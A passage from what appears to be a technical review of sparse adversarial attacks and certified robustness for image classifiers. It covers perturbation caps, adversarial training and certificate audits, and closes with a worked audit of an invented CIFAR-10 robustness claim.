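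Every combination met this target with a cap of 32/255 or lower, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. On one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered L1-APGD's success rate from 96.0% to 92.7%. Under that cap, the attacker has to change at least 64 values to use the whole budget of 4. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on large changes to a few values, so an L1 result does not measure robustness to sparse changes alone.

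The cap has to be enforced during the attack's search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped L1-APGD's largest changes to 16/255 only after the attack had finished, it succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when the cap was built into the search. For FMN, the success rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. A tester who only clipped finished perturbations would wrongly conclude that the attacks needed concentrated changes.

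Results on adversarially trained networks were more mixed. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, though it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images even without a cap. On two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. Those networks had learned to resist small changes to every value, so the attack probably needed some larger ones.

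Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial training also affects how many pixels an attack changes. They trained nine network architectures on attacks with norms between L1 and L2. For each network, they set the attack budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual level. After adversarial training, attacks at or near L1 had to change a much larger share of the pixels, and on some transformers nearly the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

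That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. An L1 attack needs a larger budget to reduce a more robust network's accuracy to a third, and a larger budget naturally changes more pixels, since no value can move by more than 1. The attacks also weren't designed to change as few pixels as possible. L1-APGD usually changed more pixels than a different algorithm run with almost the same norm, so the count depends partly on the search method. Running sAA or GRS on these networks would test the conclusion directly.

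### Checking a certified claim

A certificate applies to one particular classifier. With randomized ablation, it covers the majority vote over thousands of partly hidden copies of an image, but not the network that casts the votes. If a company certifies the vote but saves time by running the network once on the whole image, the resulting prediction has no guarantee. A tester should also check that the proof covers the actual votes. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing fails this check because it replaces the votes with an approximation and doesn't bound the approximation's error.

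The confidence level matters more when a system issues many certificates. At 95% confidence per image, up to 50 in 1,000 certificates may be wrong on average, compared with up to one at 99.9%. The tester should also check how often the system abstains under attack, since attackers can force abstentions even within the certified radius.

The time and memory needed for inference are difficult to compare across methods. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that randomized smoothing needs many passes through the network, but these can run in parallel and need only enough memory for the model. Bound propagation typically needs a single pass, but it takes a lot of time and memory. Cullen and colleagues recommend reporting hardware requirements, computing time and the scope for parallel processing together.

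An evaluation should also compare the certified radius with plausible attacks. The best median radius for randomized ablation on ImageNet was 16 pixels, or about 0.03% of the image, while a sticker covering 1% of the image would change about 500 pixels. A radius can also be too large. Changing 25 pixels can alter how people read an MNIST digit, so a certificate for more than that may require the classifier to keep a label that is no longer correct.

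Finally, the tester can attack the certified images. One successful attack within the radius disproves a deterministic certificate, and more failures than the confidence level allows cast doubt on a randomized one. This test can also expose programming errors, such as the one in auto_LiRPA's L0 verification. An attack on a randomized classifier must change the majority vote, and confirming that change takes a large sample.

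### Do certificates imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, and doesn't show that the current label is right. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the random votes. This useless classifier can certify every image. Similarly, an attacker may produce an image that has both a wrong label and a certificate.

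Certified accuracy already accounts for the useless classifier, because it counts only correctly classified images. The objection is stronger for a deployed system, where nobody knows the true label of a new image.

Even there, a certificate can be useful. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies its label against 8 changed pixels, and any attacker has changed at most 8. The original image then lies within the certified radius, so the system would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error. If an attacker did change the label, they must have altered at least 9 pixels. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same when the attacker is limited in this way. The disagreement is therefore about whether attackers will stay within a limit they are free to exceed.

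They may also choose a different kind of change. Cullen and colleagues show that a guarantee in one norm can be very weak in another. For example, a certificate for changes to 8 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image doesn't cover shifting every value by one brightness step, since that changes all 1,024 pixels.

The paper also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where adversarial examples can't exist, and recommends giving only trusted users access to them. Attackers can use this information to search with less computation, but they still can't find an adversarial example inside a valid radius. Keeping certificates secret also offers little protection against someone with the network's weights, who can compute many certificates independently.

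Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. They argue that even a partial improvement may do harm if people mistake it for complete protection. This claim about human behavior is plausible, though the paper supports it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. More precise wording would remove much of the risk. "Correct on 41.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, whichever 24 pixels an attacker changes" is a real guarantee, and few people would mistake it for complete security.

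### A worked audit

Suppose a paper presents a new CIFAR-10 network with 88% clean accuracy. It reports 80% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, based on 1,000 images and projected sPGD alone. The 80% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. It would also be a record-level result, since the ConvNeXt network trained with Fast-LS-L0 kept 78.6% under the stronger sAA. The network, the claim and the outcomes below are invented. An auditor could run the following tests in order:

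1. Check what the attack was allowed to do. The saved images should differ from the originals in at most 20 pixels, with every value in the valid range. If the limit was really 20 channel values, the paper has to repeat its test with a pixel budget. If the defense includes a filter or detector, all further attacks must target it together with the network.
2. Repeat sPGD with 5, 20, 100 and 1,024 pixels. The largest budget lets the attacker replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to almost zero. If it stays high, sPGD is failing and the 80% says nothing about robustness. A steep fall shows that the attack works at large budgets, though it may still miss adversarial images at 20 pixels.
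3. Run Sparse-RS for 10,000 iterations on the images that sPGD didn't break. If accuracy stays close to 80%, severe gradient masking is unlikely. If it drops to 50%, the claim of 80% is false, and the remaining tests only determine how far off it was.
4. Run unprojected sPGD and GRS on the remaining images, then repeat GRS with more steps and a new random seed. Count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. If the extra computation lowers accuracy by less than a point, these searches are probably near their limit. If accuracy keeps falling, the paper should say so.
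5. Try patches that fit the same budget, such as two 3 × 3 squares or one 4 × 5 rectangle. Any new success lowers the robust accuracy at 20 pixels. A large drop would mean that the network resists scattered changes much better than clustered ones.
6. Run L1-AutoAttack with a budget of 12. A result near zero wouldn't contradict the 20-pixel claim, but it would rule out a broader claim of robustness to L1 attacks. A high result would support that broader claim without adding evidence about 20 full pixel changes.
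7. Look for a certificate. Current exact verifiers can't handle this budget on a network of this size, so there will probably be no useful lower bound. Adding randomized ablation would create a different classifier, with its own clean accuracy and its own certificate.

If Sparse-RS lowers robust accuracy to 52%, the other pixel attacks to 47%, and the patches to 41%, the paper could report that robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 41% on these images, with no proven minimum. That is about half the original claim, but the network might still be a useful advance, because L1-trained networks keep only about 17% under sAA at the same budget, even without patch attacks.
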